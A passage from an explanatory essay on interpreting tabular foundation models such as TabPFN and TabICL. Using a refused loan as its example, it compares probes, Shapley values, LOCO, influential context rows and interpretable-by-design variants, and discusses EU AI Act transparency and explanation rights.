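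The bank also can't train a probe on its own customers to read the effect of debt for a real applicant, because it doesn't know the true effect among them. It would have to train the probe on synthetic tables and then apply it to the loan table, which works only if the network encodes the effect the same way in both. Gupta and colleagues found no such shared code for coefficients, although the design of their test may explain that result.

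The probe's reading would also have to be accurate enough for a single table. Suppose the effect of debt has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tables and the probe has an R² of 0.90. The probe's typical error is then 0.3 × √0.10 ≈ 0.09. If it returns 0.05 for the bank's table, the bank can't tell whether the model treats debt as raising or lowering the risk.

Even an accurate reading may not help anyone judge the refusal. If it showed that the network uses the applicant's postcode as a sign of default, the refusal would be more transparent, but the bank would have less reason to trust the decision.

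The model may also be wrong about borrowers. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) stresses that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world. It cites a study of models trained on single-cell gene activity, in which attention patterns reflected which genes are active together rather than which genes regulate others. Similarly, an encoded effect of debt might reflect only that indebted customers default more often, not that paying off the debt would make this applicant a safer borrower.

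### Who needs to know what

The applicant, the bank's model validator (who checks the model before and during use), the developer and the regulator have different questions about the refusal. The table compares how three kinds of information could help them.

| | Needs to know | Internal features | Attribution to columns | Influential context rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What counted against them, and whether the records are correct | Little, unless someone translates them into facts about the applicant | Which columns raised the predicted risk | Similar past customers, if the bank may disclose them |
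| Validator | Where the model fails and whether it relies on unsuitable data | Weaknesses to test for | Reliance on a column such as postcode | Wrong or outdated records behind a prediction |
| Developer | What causes an error and how to fix it | Which step in the network goes wrong | Which inputs trigger the error | Whether the bank's data cause the error |
| Regulator | Whether the bank met its duties and can support its reasons | Supporting evidence, if others can reproduce it | A repeatable check on the stated reasons | A check on data quality |

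An applicant may benefit most from knowing whether an error in the bank's file caused the refusal. If the file wrongly lists three missed payments, the bank can correct the entry and run the model again. If the prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.25, the error caused the refusal. The bank can establish this without knowing how the network represents missed payments.

The validator has a harder problem, because the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Tests on past customers provide little evidence about the kinds of people the bank has always refused. None of the three kinds of information can supply the missing outcomes, but influential rows could at least show that a prediction depends on a few customers who barely resemble the applicant.

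### Attribution when refitting is cheap

Attribution methods divide a prediction, or a model's overall performance, among the columns. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, adapted several of them to the first TabPFN. One is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO:

LOCOⱼ = (average error without column j) − (average error with all columns).

Measuring each column's importance by leaving it out usually means training a new model for every column. TabPFN needs only another pass with the column missing from both the context and the query rows. The result describes how much the column matters across the whole table, so it can't explain why one applicant was refused.

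Shapley values can. They average a column's contribution over every order in which one could add the columns. Suppose the loan table has only two columns, debt and missed payments, and the model predicts the following risks for the applicant:

| Columns available | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Debt | 0.20 |
| Missed payments | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. Missed payments add 0.20 or 0.40, for a value of 0.30. The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between the prediction of 0.60 and the starting point of 0.10. The value of 0.30 measures the effect of knowing the payment record compared with not knowing it. The applicant wants to compare three missed payments with none, and deleting three wrongly recorded missed payments wouldn't necessarily lower the risk by 0.30.

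The calculation needs predictions for an applicant whose payment record is unknown. The usual approximation keeps the full context and fills in payment records from other customers, then averages the predictions. Rundel and colleagues instead remove the column from the whole table and run TabPFN again, which avoids the approximation. With n context rows, m query rows, M sets of columns and L filled-in values per set, the costs grow as

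filling in: n² + n·m·M·L; removing: (n² + n·m)·M.

Rundel and colleagues point out that removal takes less computation than filling in when there are about as many query rows as context rows. With 1,000 of each, 100 sets of columns and 10 filled-in values, the formulas give about 1 billion units of work for filling in and 200 million for removal. But for a single refused applicant, they give 2 million for filling in and 100 million for removal, if all the filled-in rows fit into memory at once.

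In Mindful Modeler's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, Christoph Molnar timed two ways of measuring a column's importance to TabICL, shuffling the column and removing it. The shuffling method, permutation importance, shuffles one column among the test rows and measures the loss in performance. With 700 context rows and 300 test rows, this took 104 seconds on a laptop because it required 26 times as many predictions as an ordinary run. Removing a column took about as long as shuffling it. For a random forest, which makes predictions quickly but has to be retrained when a column is removed, removal took about ten times as long.

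Prior Labs has since sped up repeated predictions by storing the processed context, which it reports makes SHAP calculations up to 120 times faster in TabPFN-3. The stored context can be reused as long as the context rows stay the same, so it suits filling in column values better than removing columns, which changes the context for every set of columns.

The choice between permutation importance and LOCO also affects what the explanation means. Molnar describes permutation importance as true to the model and LOCO as true to the data. Suppose two columns hold the same normalised debt figure, one from the bank and one from a credit agency, and the label is a risk score equal to that figure. A model that predicts the average of the two columns makes no errors. Shuffling the agency's column raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which shows that the model relies on it. If the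 bank removes that column and runs the model again, the remaining column is enough to predict the score, so LOCO is 0.

A validator who asks whether the current model relies on the agency's figure needs the first result, while a bank deciding whether to keep buying the figure needs the second. The two results are easy to confuse with a tabular foundation model because the weights are the same in both cases. Only the context differs, but it determines how the network uses the columns.

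### Past customers as an explanation

The bank could also explain the refusal by identifying the past customers who influenced it. Rundel and colleagues measured the value of context rows in three ways: removing one row at a time, calculating how sensitive the error is to small changes in a row, and estimating Shapley values for rows instead of columns. They measured each row's effect on overall error because they wanted to choose a good context when a table exceeded the first TabPFN's limit of about 1,000 rows. To explain one refusal, the bank would instead measure each row's effect on the prediction for that applicant.

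Models that predict by a weighted vote among context rows show each row's weight directly, but a row's weight isn't the same as its influence on the prediction. Suppose two past customers who defaulted each have a weight of 0.30 in the vote on a loan applicant. One who repaid also has 0.30, and others who repaid share the remaining 0.10. The predicted risk of default is 0.60. Removing one of the defaulters would lower it to 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, which is still a refusal. Removing the customer who repaid and had a weight of 0.30 would raise it to 0.60/0.70 = 0.86, a larger change even though the two customers have equal weights. In a real network, removing a row would also change the activations of the others.

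Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, turn TabICL into a model that predicts only by such a vote. Their model, KernelICL, replaces the output stage with

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ κ(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ κ(x, xᵢ).

In one version, κ(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²), where h is a row's final activation after a learned linear map and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Another version gives the k nearest rows equal weight.

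Distances between activations would mean little if the network processed context rows and query rows differently. Miftachov and colleagues therefore run every context row through the network a second time as a query, which raised the distance-based version's accuracy from 82.44% to 82.87%. This precaution is incomplete because the second copy can still attend to its labelled original in the context.

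SoftKNN-ICL, a soft nearest-neighbour classifier that Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger introduced in 2025, also averages the labels of context rows. It treats query rows and context rows differently, so its weights aren't similarities in one space. Miftachov and colleagues tested a version of their model built this way. The results below are averages over 55 binary classification datasets. "Spread" is the number of equally weighted rows that would give the same entropy as the vote, as a percentage of all context rows.

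| Model | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of several passes | 83.33% | – |
| TabICL, one pass | 83.05% | – |
| KernelICL, distance-based | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| KernelICL, built like SoftKNN-ICL | 82.79% | 47.35% |
| KernelICL, k chosen for each dataset | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| KernelICL, five nearest rows | 81.28% | 0.28% |

Miftachov and colleagues call the loss in accuracy negligible, and the distance-based version loses only 0.18 points compared with one pass of TabICL. But if the bank had 10,000 past customers, a spread of 28.63% would correspond to a vote among about 2,860 of them, too many for anyone to examine. The version with five neighbours is practical to inspect, but it loses 1.8 points.

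They also tried to describe which features the learned similarity depends on. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL's five nearest patients were more alike in glucose and body mass index, relative to the other columns, than the nearest patients in the raw data. Both are known risk factors for diabetes. The bank could run the same comparison for the refused applicant, to see whether the model had picked customers with similar debts or from the same postcode.

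### A linear rule for each applicant

TICL³, which Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, built on TabICLv2, gives each applicant a set of coefficients. It works as follows:

1. TabICLv2 predicts the label of every context row without access to that row's own label.
2. TICL³ fits one linear model to these predictions across the whole table.
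3. For each query row, it finds the 400 context rows with the most similar activations and fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on them.
4. It adds the two sets of coefficients and uses the sum to predict the query row's label.

If the shared coefficient for debt is 0.10 and the local correction is 0.05, an applicant whose debt is two standard deviations above average has a contribution of 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 from debt. Unlike a Shapley value, this number is part of the calculation that produces the score. (TICL³ then clips and rescales the scores to get probabilities, so the contributions no longer add up exactly to the final probability.)

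On four collections of classification datasets, TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 and 0.7 to 1.8 points more accurate than the best tree-based method. It produced a prediction with its explanation in 27 milliseconds. LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions around one case, took about 15 seconds, and a standard method of estimating Shapley values took 54 seconds.

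Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients don't explain how a column affected the activations, the choice of similar rows or the coefficients themselves. For example, postcode could have a coefficient of zero for the refused applicant and still determine which 400 customers TICL³ used. With a different postcode, the model might use other customers, fit a different coefficient for debt and approve the loan, so the bank would be wrong to tell the applicant that postcode played no role.

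A coefficient that produces the prediction may not identify the columns that matter in the data. Eisenberg and colleagues tested this on four synthetic tasks in which they knew the relevant columns for each row. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 if it selects exactly the right columns and 0 if it selects none of them. TICL³ averaged 0.54, the best result among the models with built-in explanations. Four attribution methods applied to the ordinary TabICLv2 averaged between 0.60 and 0.71, and each beat TICL³ on every task. Eisenberg and colleagues include the attribution results only for reference, because attribution scores don't determine any prediction.

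Another of their tests replaces each column's values with the column's average, starting with the columns that most support the prediction, and measures how steadily the predicted probability falls. Removing TICL³'s local correction raised its score on this test from 0.53 to 0.61 but lowered its accuracy from 89.9% to 76.1%. A good score can therefore reflect a model that is easy to explain because it is too simple.

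### The best case for looking inside

Examining a model's internals can reveal faults that accurate predictions hide. Posner and colleagues describe a study in which models predicted the paths of planets accurately, but probing showed that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics. This is a reason to distrust their predictions in unfamiliar conditions. Similarly, a validator might discover that a loan model predicts well without having learned how debt and income combine, and then test it on applicants with unusual combinations of the two.

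Column attributions can miss such weaknesses because they show only each column's net effect. Suppose one attention head uses postcode to raise the applicant's risk by 0.15 and another uses it to lower the risk by 0.15. Postcode's attribution would be about zero. When the bank updates its table of past customers, only the first effect might remain, so postcode would raise the risk. A validator who knew about both heads would know to test for this.

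Internal experiments could also check attributions such as Shapley values. To calculate a Shapley value, the software may combine the applicant's debt with another customer's income, creating an applicant who could not exist. The result then depends partly on how the model handles such impossible cases. Zhao and colleagues' method leaves the applicant's data intact and instead weakens one column's messages inside the network. If weakening the messages from postcode changed the prediction but postcode's Shapley value was zero, the validator would have a reason to investigate. The internal experiment could also be misleading, since it may create unnatural activations.

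Developers have the most direct use for such findings because they can change the network or its training. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that TabPFN v2 gives irrelevant columns too much weight on certain simple tables could guide such a change. Predicting failures has been less successful so far. Biloš and colleagues used their readout rules to predict failures, but boosted trees, which use neither rule, often did just as badly in those cases.

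A finding is much more useful to the bank if it applies to more than one fit, because the bank's table changes as customers repay or default. If different fits share a code for the effect of debt, the bank could read it again after each update, while a finding about one fit would need new experiments every time. Ordinary testing, such as varying the postcode for 10,000 applicants, may also reveal a problem sooner than searching for the attention head responsible.

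### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, as the National Law Review notes. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. In the loan example, the bank is the deployer.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things:

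- the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness and known risks
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and details of the data
- where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output
- the measures for human oversight.

Nothing in this list requires the provider to know which quantities the network encodes. The item on explaining outputs comes closest, but attributions or the weights of past customers could provide that explanatory information. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* also links this item to general explainability techniques.

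*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives the applicant their own right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

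For the refused loan, the bank might explain that the model predicted a 0.60 risk of default, that the bank's limit is 0.40, and that missed payments and debt contributed most to the prediction. The bank would need sound evidence for the claim about missed payments and debt, but Article 86 doesn't require an account of the network's activations. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion article published by AlgoSoc, its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent right.

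In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

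It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Omnibus doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't address. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. It is therefore uncertain whether an applicant refused a loan before then could rely on Article 86.
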